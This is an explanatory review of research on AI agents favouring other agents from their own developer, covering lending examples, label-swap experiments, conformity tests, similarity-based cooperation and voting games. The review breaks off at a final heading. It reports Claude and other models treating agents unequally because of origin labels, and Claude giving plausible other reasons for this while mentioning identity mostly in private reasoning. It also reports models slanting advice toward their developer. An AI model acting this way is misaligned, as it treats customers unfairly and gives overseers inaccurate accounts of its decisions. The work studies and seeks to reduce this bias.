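# Reducing favouritism by developer origin among AI agents: reputation registries, neutral enforcement, common standards, and hiding or disclosing origin

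## What is origin-based favouritism among AI agents?

Origin-based favouritism is the tendency of an AI agent to treat other agents better when they run on a model from its own developer. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, usually a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) equipped with tools and instructions. Agents increasingly deal with one another directly, so when one favours another, it affects the people and firms they act for.

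Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example from lending. A lender runs its loan service through an agent, and customers send their own agents to negotiate. If the lender's agent gives less credit to agents running on OpenAI's GPT models than to agents running on Anthropic's Claude, two customers with the same income and repayment history get different loans only because their agents use different models. The customers may not have thought about that choice. The lender may also lose money, since its agent could be giving some customers better terms than their business warrants.

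The case is hypothetical, but lenders already use AI to handle borrowers who ask for more time or smaller payments, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026). On the customers' side, *Six in ten Aussies open to AI agents applying for credit* (Martin, 2026) reports a survey of 481 credit-active Australians for the data company Experian, in which 59% said they would be comfortable with an AI agent applying for credit on their behalf and 77% said they would let one negotiate.

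### Developer, operator and agent

An agent's "identity" or "origin" can mean at least three things. The developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and that the agent acts for. The agent itself is a particular deployed system, with its own instructions, tools and history.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) makes these distinctions to trace harmful agents back to whoever deployed them. It describes the operator as holding the account with the model's host and controlling the agent's objectives, tools and standing instructions. The host sees only the text that passes in and out of the model. The host may not be the developer, because services such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI run open models that other organisations trained.

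The individual agent is harder to define. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the "instance" as its unit, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history of interaction. Two instances of the same system can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. *AI Identity* (2026) also points out that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run many instances at once, and that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

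Origin here means the developer or model family behind an agent, not its operator. An origin label is any visible statement of it, true or false. In the lending case, the lender operates one agent and the customer operates the other. The lender's and customer's interests conflict even if both agents run on Claude. The origin label on the customer's agent is weak evidence of whether the customer will repay.

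An agent's developer and operator can also be hidden separately. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on China's national agent-identity layer, argues that operators who are individuals or small firms have good reason not to reveal their legal identity to every platform and counterparty. An agent could keep its operator's name private and still disclose its developer, which is the information that triggers favouritism.

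### The favouritism gap

The favouritism gap is how much better an agent treats same-origin agents than other agents in otherwise identical situations:

gap = treatment of same-origin agents − treatment of other-origin agents

Suppose an auditor writes 100 requests for a lower interest rate and sends each one twice to a lender's agent that runs on Claude, changing only the origin label. The agent grants 70 requests when they carry a Claude label and 50 when they carry a GPT label, a gap of 20 percentage points. A gap of zero means equal treatment. The gap can also be negative. Cassel and colleagues found that Grok, xAI's model family, treated other Grok agents worse than it treated outsiders.

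Researchers measure favouritism as the difference between how an agent treats its own group and how it treats outsiders, but they use different units. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, subtract the probability of cooperating with an outsider from the probability of cooperating with a group member, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, subtracts the points, out of ten, that an agent gives an outsider from the points it gives a group member. A gap of 0.2 in the first study may or may not represent the same degree of favouritism in practice as a gap of 2 points in the second.

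The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it is a bonus for the agent's own kind and how much is a penalty on the others. Suppose the auditor sends the 100 requests a third time with no label, and the lender's agent grants 65. Then 5 of the 20 points are a bonus and 15 are a penalty. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), an experiment on how readily models go along with a labelled group's opinion, the penalty was larger than the bonus. Researchers draw a similar distinction in people. Axelrod and Hammond (2003) note in *The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior* that favouring one's own group and hostility to outsiders appear to be uncorrelated in the human data.

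### Four routes to unequal treatment

The same 20-point gap can arise in four ways, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

An agent may favour or disfavour another agent because of a label stating its origin. For example, a lender's agent might change its decision because it reads that a customer's agent runs on GPT. To isolate this effect, Cassel and colleagues put false labels on agents. Claude Opus 4.8 gave resources to a GPT-5.5 agent 51% of the time when it was labelled as Opus, but to an Opus agent only 15% of the time when it was labelled as GPT-5.5.

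Even without a label, the customer's agent can reveal its origin through its messages, because models differ in how they write. Cassel and colleagues cite earlier work in which models acting as judges recognised their own text and preferred it. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes experiments that gave agents the wrong family name in some runs and a neutral name in others, to separate the effect of the label from that of writing style. The label has an effect if agents treat a misnamed agent according to its false name, and the text has an effect if they treat it according to the model that actually wrote the messages.

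**Relying on records shared only within one group.** The lender's agent may have no bias towards agents from its own developer and still treat them differently from others. Suppose it checks each customer's agent against a store of past dealings that only its own developer's agents read and write. A same-origin agent will have a history there, while an outsider will have either no record or a mistaken one that no one else's records can correct. In Nakamura and Masuda's mathematical model, every player judges all the others by the same rule, regardless of group, but favouritism still appears because reputations circulate only within each group.

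**Steering business to the developer's own products.** In this form, an agent favours its developer as a company, and the other agent matters only as a customer. The lender's agent might offer better terms to customers who pay through a service that the agent's developer sells. Training, an instruction or a commercial deal could produce this. The evidence so far is indirect, since it concerns advice to users and not deals between agents. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned that the user might invest in a certain company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

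### When the difference is real

Some unequal treatment has a sound reason. If agents built on one model misstated their customers' income more often than other agents did, a lender that took this into account would be pricing a risk. Cassel and colleagues similarly allow that a model may have better grounds for trusting another that reasons the same way it does.

Changing only the label helps a lot in distinguishing favouritism from a judgement of quality, because the agent and its conduct stay the same. It isn't conclusive, though, because the lender's agent may be using the label as a clue to quality, as a hurried employer uses the name of a university. Betley and colleagues found both favouritism and this use of labels in one experiment. They asked coding agents to grade answers that were all written by one model but attributed to several. All the graders gave higher marks to answers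 attributed to a more capable model, which is a guess about quality, though a wrong one here. Anthropic's Claude Code also marked answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 above answers attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of the two sets of answers. Quality cannot fully explain a ranking that reverses with the grader's own origin, because a real difference in quality should look the same to either grader.

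Asking the agent what it expects also helps. In one of Cassel and colleagues' settings, Claude Opus 4.8 rated Opus and GPT-5.5 about equally capable, at roughly 75 out of 100 each, but still gave resources to Opus agents much more often. Stated ratings may not reflect what drives a decision, so this is only supporting evidence.

A stronger check is to supply the individual's own record. Chen showed models a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider. Of fifteen OpenAI models, eleven sided with the outsider, and the four smallest sided with their group. An agent that uses origin as a stand-in for reliability should stop doing so once it has better information, and if it still favours its own kind, reliability can't justify the preference. The most direct test for a lender is to offer both groups the same terms and compare their default rates. Even where the rates differ, a lender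 that doesn't look at individual records penalises careful customers because other people whose agents run on similar models defaulted.

### The donation game, tags and strategies

Much of the theory behind the proposed remedies comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread when individuals inherit or copy the successful ones. Its basic tool here is the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. A lender that lets a borrower skip a payment is in roughly this position if the delay costs the lender 1 and saves the borrower 3.

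When two players each decide whether to help the other, the donation game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. With c = 1 and b = 3, two players who help each other earn 2 each, and two who refuse earn nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. Refusing therefore earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn more if both help than if both refuse.

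A tag is a visible marker of group membership with no value of its own. Axelrod and Hammond define it as a characteristic that others can observe when they meet an agent and that tends to pass to the agent's offspring. In their simulation, it is one of four colours. Agents that share a tag form an in-group, and all others are the out-group. An origin label works much like a tag, and a developer's name passes from one model to its successor. But unlike tags such as skin colour or native language, which are hard for a person to change, an origin label is a line of text that an operator can delete or forge.

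A player who can see tags may treat the in-group and the out-group differently. The ethnocentric strategy is to help only the in-group, and universal cooperation is to help everyone. The other two strategies are to help nobody and to help only the out-group. "Ethnocentric" is a technical term here and implies nothing about attitudes.

In this example, two agents from developer X and two from developer Y each meet every other agent once, with the payoffs above. Each agent therefore meets one partner of its own origin and two of the other. The table shows each agent's total payoff.

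| | Y's agents help everyone | Y's agents are ethnocentric |
|---|---|---|
| **X's agents help everyone** | X: 6, Y: 6 | X: 0, Y: 8 |
| **X's agents are ethnocentric** | X: 8, Y: 0 | X: 2, Y: 2 |

Developers, like their agents, face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever Y's agents do, X's agents earn 2 more by turning ethnocentric, and the same holds for Y, so both turn ethnocentric and their earnings fall from 6 to 2. A developer that trained its agents to treat everyone alike would put them at a disadvantage if its rival did not do the same. This incentive drives Axelrod and Hammond's simulation, in which about three-quarters of the population ended up ethnocentric.

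In this calculation, agents meet only once and nobody learns how they behaved. A reputation that followed them would change the result. Language models also do not inherit strategies from successful parents, so the comparison holds only to the extent that developers and operators keep the versions of their agents that earn more and discard the rest.

### Four measures and a conflict

Four measures might narrow the gap. Platforms or operators can hide the origin label. Developers can pool their reputation records in a shared registry that agents from every developer write to and read from. A neutral body can enforce equal treatment, which requires a way to detect breaches. Common technical standards can specify how agents of different origins communicate and what they disclose, so that dealing with another developer's agent is no harder than dealing with one from the same developer.

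Hiding an agent's origin removes the cue that label-based favouritism depends on, but it can also remove some of the information needed to trace a harmful act to whoever is responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead calls for verifiable identifiers that establish which agent did what and on whose behalf, with model developers supplying proof of the underlying model's provenance.

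## Do AI agents favour agents of their own origin, and why?

Some AI agents favour others of their own origin, though they may do so in one task and not in another. Four studies published between August and November 2026 measured whom an agent helps, whose wrong answers it accepts, how it divides points between groups, and whether it cooperates with an agent described as similar to itself. The studies also give evidence about the cause, which matters for the choice of remedy. For example, hiding origin labels may do little about a habit that agents pick up by watching one another.

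### Which models favour their own family

Cassel and colleagues paired five models with one another: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In each session, one model could help another or show concern for it, and a label stated which model the other was. In three of the seven settings, the deciding model held a resource both agents needed: slots on a computing cluster, capacity for running software tests, or a purchasing budget. In the other four, it managed a subagent that a reviewer was insulting, worked near an agent that was failing at a mathematical proof, monitored a conversation in which one agent abused another, or designed an experiment that could distress the model under study.

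Averaged over the settings, Claude helped or showed concern in 48% of cases when the other model was a Claude and in 36% when it was not. Gemini also treated its own family better, and Grok treated its own family worse. The study reports no overall lean towards or against their own families for GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are some of the clearest:

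| Deciding model | What it could do | For its own model | For the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Share testing capacity | 75% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Share the purchasing budget | 45% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Offer help with the proof | 60% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Offer help with the proof | 30% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | Share testing capacity | 50% | 97.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | Share the purchasing budget | 0% | 24% |

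Claude shared resources more readily with its own kind, but it was no more likely to comfort an insulted subagent that was also Claude. Gemini favoured its own kind mainly when the other agent was struggling or under attack. Some of these gaps were more reliable than others. When the researchers repeated the testing-capacity and purchasing sessions with Claude on both sides, it shared in 68% and 65% of them, respectively, so it was still generous to its own kind. In the monitoring setting, Claude at first stepped in 22 percentage points more often for a subagent with its own name, but the difference shrank to under 3 points in a larger rerun.

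Every model shared less testing capacity with Grok agents than with most others. One likely reason is that Grok agents often don't ask, and agents that don't ask rarely receive any. On the computing cluster, they requested a slot in only 23% of sessions, against 86% or more for every other model. In the monitoring setting, the victim's messages were scripted, so asking played no part. Grok intervened there in 95% of cases for a victim labelled Grok and in 95% to 100% for the others. A small penalty would be hard to detect at rates so close to the maximum, but there was no sign of hostility to the Grok name.

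Favouritism seems limited to particular models in particular tasks, with no general pattern across the five models. Cassel and colleagues compared same-model pairs with all other pairs in seven sets of results, using a test that allows for some models giving more and others receiving more. Only offers of help with the proof differed significantly, at 20% for same-model pairs and 6.8% for the rest, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the seven tests.

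A less controlled experiment in the same study had a similar result. Nine agents, three each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, played separate copies of the video game Pokémon Red for about 36 hours and shared a chat channel. They addressed 21.8% of their messages to agents from their own developer, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen recipients at random. This was a single episode, and it measured attention rather than generosity, but it suggests that agents don't automatically cluster by developer when nothing prompts them to.

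Favouritism can also affect whom an agent believes. *LLMs Trust Their Own* adapts a 1950s experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often repeat an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else in the room give it. The paper tested twelve open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it answered correctly, it saw the question again in a fresh conversation, along with the answers of seven scripted participants who all chose the same wrong option. With no group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

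When the seven participants carried the model's own family name, that figure rose to 16.4%. It rose for ten of the twelve models, but the average rise was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a change that large about 9% of the time. This was mainly because of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which followed the crowd far more than the others when participants had no label, and less when they had any label. Without it, the average rise is 4.4 points and clearly significant. Dropping an outlier after seeing the results gives weaker evidence than a planned test, so same-family favouritism is likely here but not established.

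The evidence for a penalty on outsiders is stronger. When the seven participants were labelled GPT, an outside family for all twelve models, conformity fell significantly, to 6.9%. This distrust helped in the experiment because the majority was wrong. But the models had no better evidence against the majority's answer than before. They discounted it because of who gave it, and could discount a correct answer for the same reason.

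The study also found that models followed a wrong majority from their own group more often when one of the seven participants, an outsider, gave the correct answer. Averaged over several kinds of group label, they did so 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the majority was unanimous. In Asch's experiments on people, by contrast, a single correct ally was enough for most subjects to stop following the majority. If the models' behaviour carries over to working systems, an agent from another developer that spots a mistake could make the others hold to it more firmly.

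### What the name does by itself

A gap between families could have causes other than the label. Claude agents might, for example, write requests that other Claude agents find more persuasive. Cassel and colleagues tested whether the label matters in the purchasing setting, where two agents buy supplies for the same department. The deciding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, has a budget of $12,382 and a list of six items costing $12,245. The other agent has no money and needs $1,987 for its own list of six or eight items. If Claude pays for that list, it must leave at least one of its own items unbought. The researchers independently varied the other agent's actual model and the name Claude saw, with 80 sessions for each combination.

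| Actual model of the other agent | Claude saw "Claude Opus 4.8" | Claude saw "GPT-5.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | gave in 58.8% of sessions | gave in 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | gave in 51.3% | gave in 26.3% |

The 51% and 15% quoted in the previous section are the rates for the two mislabelled combinations. Across both actual models, agents labelled Opus received money in 55% of sessions and those labelled GPT-5.5 in 21%. The actual model made almost no difference. Across both labels, Opus received money in 37% of sessions and GPT-5.5 in 39%.

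This is the strongest evidence in the four studies that an origin label can cause unequal treatment. It covers only one deciding model, one task and one rival name, so it doesn't show whether Gemini's lean has the same cause. Because every session included a name, it also doesn't show whether the gap came from favouring Claude, penalising GPT or both.

Claude seldom acknowledged the influence. The researchers used a model to check 510 transcripts in which Claude dealt with another Claude for statements about whether identity affected the decision. Claude acknowledged an influence in 10.2% of them and denied one in 2.7%. In another 15.9% it mentioned the other agent's identity without stating whether it mattered, and in 70.6% it didn't mention identity. Acknowledgements were most common in the testing-capacity setting, at 35%, and absent from the monitoring, managing and proof settings. The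 researchers measured this only for Claude. They had only summaries of its reasoning, so the true rate could be higher.

Claude's stated reasons were different and sounded reasonable. In the purchasing setting, when the other agent was labelled as Claude, Claude explained its gifts as efficient in 76% of sessions. When the label named another model, Claude said in 87% of sessions that it kept the money because it needed to focus on its own task. When Claude did refer to identity, it mostly did so in its private reasoning. In one rerun, summaries of that reasoning mentioned the other agent's model in 21 of 40 sessions, while Claude's visible text mentioned it in one. An operator who reads only an agent's messages would miss nearly all of these references. Comparing the agent's decisions across labels is a much better check for favouritism.

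Even a meaningless label can produce favouritism. *LLMs Trust Their Own* also assigned models to "Group Blue" and placed them opposite a "Group Green". Conformity to a wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 4.2% when the majority was Green, a bigger drop than the GPT label produced. The models were told nothing about what the groups were, so they can't have been relying on knowledge of how Green agents behave. The study suggests that they learned the pattern from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt strangers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

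How much the label matters can also depend on the operator's instructions. Cassel and colleagues varied their description of Claude's role in the testing-capacity setting. Claude almost always shared, whatever the other model was, when told that it was responsible for outcomes across all the agents, but almost never shared when told that it was responsible for its own service. The other agent's identity made the most difference when the role description was minimal and left Claude to decide what the job required.

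### What an agent has seen its group do

In the purchasing experiment, Claude had no past dealings with the other agent. Agents in a working market will have them, and Chen studied the effect of such a history. Chen put eight agents running on the same model into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions, some when it could see the history and some when it could not. Chen ran this on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

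Letting models keep points for themselves reduced the effect of group labels more than anything else did. Earlier experiments with arbitrary groups had asked models to split points between two other agents, with nothing for the model itself. Under those rules, the label alone led GPT-4.1-mini to give its own group 6.2 more points out of ten. When Chen allowed it to keep points, the effect fell to 1.8. Across the twelve models with a strong label effect, the median fell from about 6 points to about 2. When a model has nothing to lose by its choice, the label is all it has to go on, and it may simply act out the part that the prompt suggests. Studies that rely on such choices probably overstate how much favouritism would appear when agents must give up something to be generous.

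By contrast, history had a larger effect when giving had a cost. For GPT-4.1-mini, it added 3.8 points, compared with only 0.4 when giving was free. For eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, the effect when giving had a cost was between roughly 3.5 and 8 points. It grew as the agents played more rounds, and it extended to strangers who carried a familiar label but had never taken part.

Such an effect could reflect loyalty to the group or imitation of it. To distinguish the two explanations, Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones. In one script each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other side. In a fourth, each group still favoured itself, but the particular insider the agent could give points to was stingy and the particular outsider was generous. For five of the models, the table shows how many more points,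 out of ten, the agent gave to the insider than to the outsider. A negative number means the outsider got more.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
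| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

In the third script, all eighteen models gave more to outsiders after seeing their own group do so, which loyalty can't explain. The models were copying what they had observed, and they used the group names to decide whose behaviour to copy and whom to apply it to.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favouritism when the agents generated their own history. When giving left the giver worse off, the group label increased favouritism by 0.01 points for Astra and 0.42 for Sonnet, and reduced it by 0.08 for Opus. History added less than 0.1 points for each. Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it gave its own group 5.6 points more after reading a scripted history in which each group favoured itself. The difference was 0.2 points when the script contained only Astra's own past choices, and 5.0 when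 it contained only other agents' choices. Astra had been even-handed because every agent around it was another Astra that began by splitting evenly. It might well learn to favour its own group in a market where other developers' agents already favour theirs. An audit that tests a model only among copies of itself could therefore miss favouritism that the model would show among other agents.

Opus 5.5 is an exception because it copied generosity towards outsiders but barely copied favouritism towards its own group. Chen interprets this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a capable model doesn't necessarily copy the favouritism around it.

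The last column matters for any remedy based on reputation, because visible group labels can weaken a model's reliance on an individual's record. Stronger models went by that record, as the previous section described. In Chen's test, the final choice showed only the agents' names. When the group labels appeared as well, GPT-4.1 went from favouring the generous outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the stingy insider by 0.5. A good record may therefore not be enough to prevent favouritism in a mid-sized model if the group label is shown beside it.

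In one scenario, a member of a group won a prize and shared it with the rest. This affected how other agents treated the winner, but on nearly all the models it didn't affect how they treated the other members. Chen concludes that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour rather than from a single act. One well-publicised case of fair dealing between developers' agents would therefore probably not shift expectations much.

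These findings have two limits. The size of the history effect depends on the wording of the prompt, and a plain-prose version of the prompt removed it in several small and mid-sized models, so Chen makes the strong claim only for nine stronger models. The groups were also arbitrary labels, Blue and Gold, with no meaning outside the experiment, whereas models are trained on a great deal of text about Claude and GPT and can usually identify which of them they are.

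### When similarity is a reason to cooperate

An agent might also favour its like because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice. This can be a sound argument in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate, with these payoffs:

- If both cooperate, each gets 2.
- If both defect, each gets 1.
- If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

The standard advice is to defect, since that pays 1 more whatever the other agent does. Now suppose that the other agent thinks much as you do. If you decide to cooperate, there is a probability p that it reaches the same decision, and otherwise it defects. If you decide to defect, it defects too. Then:

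expected payoff from cooperating = 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

expected payoff from defecting = 1

Cooperating is better when p is above one half. When p is 80%, cooperating yields an average of 1.6, compared with 1 for not cooperating. When p is 30%, it yields only 0.6. By the same reasoning, helping is better in the donation game of the previous section when p × b > c, or p > c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, p must be above one third.

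Philosophers disagree about whether this argument is valid. Causal decision theory holds that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Since its decision doesn't cause the other agent's decision, it should defect even against an exact copy of itself. Evidential decision theory holds that an agent should also consider what its choice is evidence of. Its decision to cooperate is good evidence that its copy is cooperating too, so it should cooperate. The question seemed remote when it concerned only people, who are never exact copies, but it is more practical for AI agents because two of them may run on the same model.

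In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way. They had nine models play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. In other runs, the researchers told the models how similar the other agent's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

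The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of stated similarity because it treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the stated similarity was 80%, then declined to zero at 100% similarity, a pattern that fits neither theory.

The models that cooperated seem to have calculated that it would benefit them. In their written reasoning, they nearly always considered their own payoff and rarely mentioned the good of both agents. As the stated similarity rose, they argued more often that two similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion. They also responded to the stakes roughly as the formula predicts. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell from 50% to 20% and then 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek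 and the open model Gemma 4 began to cooperate almost fully at similarity levels of 10% to 30%. Some details depend on how a model fills gaps in the prompt. In a few cases, a model assumed that an agent that didn't match its choice would make the opposite one, which raises the original threshold to 75%.

None of this was favouritism by origin, since the prompts gave a similarity score and no developer's name. Expecting a similar agent to act alike can justify favouritism by origin only if that agent faces a choice that affects you. In the purchasing experiment, the other agent had nothing to give back, so Claude couldn't gain from expecting it to act alike. The same is true of the lending example. A lender's agent decides on a loan now, and the model behind the customer's agent has no say in whether the customer repays it months later.

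One possible defence of the practice works only if the other agent really is a copy. Two copies both do better if each follows a rule of sharing whenever it holds the money, because neither knows in advance which of them will hold it. Some of Claude's reasoning resembled this argument. One summary from the testing-capacity sessions reads, "Since both parties are effectively me, I lean toward maximizing joint welfare." But Claude gave to a GPT-5.5 agent under a false name almost as often as to a real Opus.

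Sharing a developer is also weak evidence that two agents will decide alike. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions, and agents acting for a lender and a borrower have opposing instructions. Models from different developers can also be similar. When Kundu and colleagues compared five models from four developers on questions about moral choices, personality, decision theory and expert knowledge, pairs of models scored between 62% and 99% similar on everything except expert knowledge. If a GPT agent decides much as a Claude agent does, the argument for cooperating with one also applies to the other. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation followed the expectation of shared reasoning rather than a shared model.

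Finally, an agent that reasons soundly should discount poor evidence of similarity. When the prompt stated that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how an agent decides, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Models also overrated their similarity to others. When they judged it from another model's answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on the expert questions, where their answers differed widely. An agent that cooperates on such evidence is responding to a suggestion of similarity, and a developer's name could have the same effect.

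### What the studies show about cause

All four studies suggest that agents' preference for their own kind is not fixed. It varies by model and task, it reverses when an agent sees its own group favour outsiders, and much of it depends on words in the prompt. A name, a colour or a similarity score can change how one agent treats another, even when it carries no information about the other's conduct. The reason probably differs between cases. The agent may be repeating a pattern from human writing, following a norm it has observed, or inferring that the other agent has the same goals or will make the same choice. The studies don't show how much each of these contributes to favouritism by origin.

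The results differ most clearly when giving requires a sacrifice. In Chen's experiments, the effect of a bare label mostly disappeared once agents had to give something up. In the purchasing experiment, Claude had to give up at least one of its own items and had no history to learn from, yet the name still moved its decisions by 34 percentage points. One possible explanation is that "Claude" means more to a Claude model than "Blue" does. Another is that Claude could help a lot by giving up little, since forgoing one item let the other agent get its whole list. The difference may also come from the models, since Cassel and colleagues tested Opus 4.8, while Chen found almost no label effect in Opus 5.5. It is unclear whether the newer model has lost the preference or only ignores arbitrary group names. Running Chen's game with real model names would help show which.

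Evidence on whether reasoning reduces favouritism also conflicts. When *LLMs Trust Their Own* asked models to reason step by step before answering, conformity to an unlabelled wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. Group labels also lost most of their influence. Averaged over all the kinds of label, conformity was 8.1% for an in-group majority and 5.6% for an out-group one, and neither differed significantly from 6.7%. But Claude Opus 4.8 was running at a high reasoning setting when it favoured its own name. This may be because careful reasoning can find the right answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas a decision about sharing a budget has no right answer, and an agent that reasons at length can find a reasonable argument for either choice.

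## Does hiding an agent's origin stop the favouritism?

In the most direct test so far, which used voting games among open-weight models, agents split along model-family lines only when they could see each other's families. Hiding origin may achieve less in a working market, because an agent can also learn another's origin from its name, past dealings or writing style.

### Two voting games

Xavier Del Giudice and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome tested whether hiding an agent's origin stops favouritism in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Each group shared one goal, and no agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

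In Leader Election, the group chooses a representative. In each round, every agent votes for a candidate, possibly itself, and sends its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote to remove one another, and removing an agent takes about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds if it shrinks to the size of its smallest starting family before time runs out.

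The researchers ran each set-up 50 times and varied only what the agents could see:

- **Unlabelled:** agents saw only neutral names such as "agent_3".
- **Labelled:** agents saw their own family and everyone else's.
- **Mislabelled:** the researchers shuffled the family names, so that every agent had a false one and believed it to be its own.
- **Colours:** words such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names, in both matching and shuffled versions.

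To see whether a group had split, the researchers counted how often each agent, after hearing from another, cast the same vote as that agent in the next round. These counts form a network, the agreement graph, with stronger links between agents that follow each other more often. An algorithm then finds clusters of strongly linked agents without using their families as input.

The last step measures how closely the clusters match the families, using a score called adjusted mutual information (AMI). The score is 1 if, for example, nine agents from three families form three clusters that match the families exactly, and about 0 if the match is no better than chance. The table shows the range of average scores across group sizes.

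| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True | True families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled | Families on the labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| Shuffled | True families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |

The groups split in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels.

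The shuffled labels show that the label causes the split. Agents clustered with others that had the same label. If similar reasoning or writing caused the split, Qwen models would still have clustered together under false names. The clusters also matched the true families significantly in two experiments, both with families of four, three and two agents. With families of those sizes, giving every agent a false name forces all the members of one family to share the same false name, so grouping agents by label overlaps with grouping them by true family.

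The agents' messages changed too. No message named a model family when agents had no labels, but with true labels about 60% of messages did in Leader Election and over a third did in Exclusion. In one game with shuffled labels, a Qwen model labelled as GPT wrote to another agent: "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

The names' reputations can't explain the split either, because groups also split by colour. In Exclusion, the colour scores reached 0.95, higher than any score with real family names.

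### What the labels cost

Labels also made the groups slower and less successful. Averaged over the games, groups with true labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens (words and word fragments). The success rate fell from 96% to 81%. That average leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was too hard for almost every group (8% succeeded without labels and none with them).

| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels |
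|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 50% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% |

The science questions come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice problems. Agents discussed each question and elected a representative, whose answer became the group's. A split led groups to submit fewer correct answers on these questions, whereas in the two games, which have no right answer, it might do little harm beyond the delay.

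In one run, for example, a Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had chosen C, on the grounds that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, it received two messages, both from Qwen agents that had chosen C, and switched to C. The group later elected the agent it had voted for and got the question wrong.

### How far the result carries

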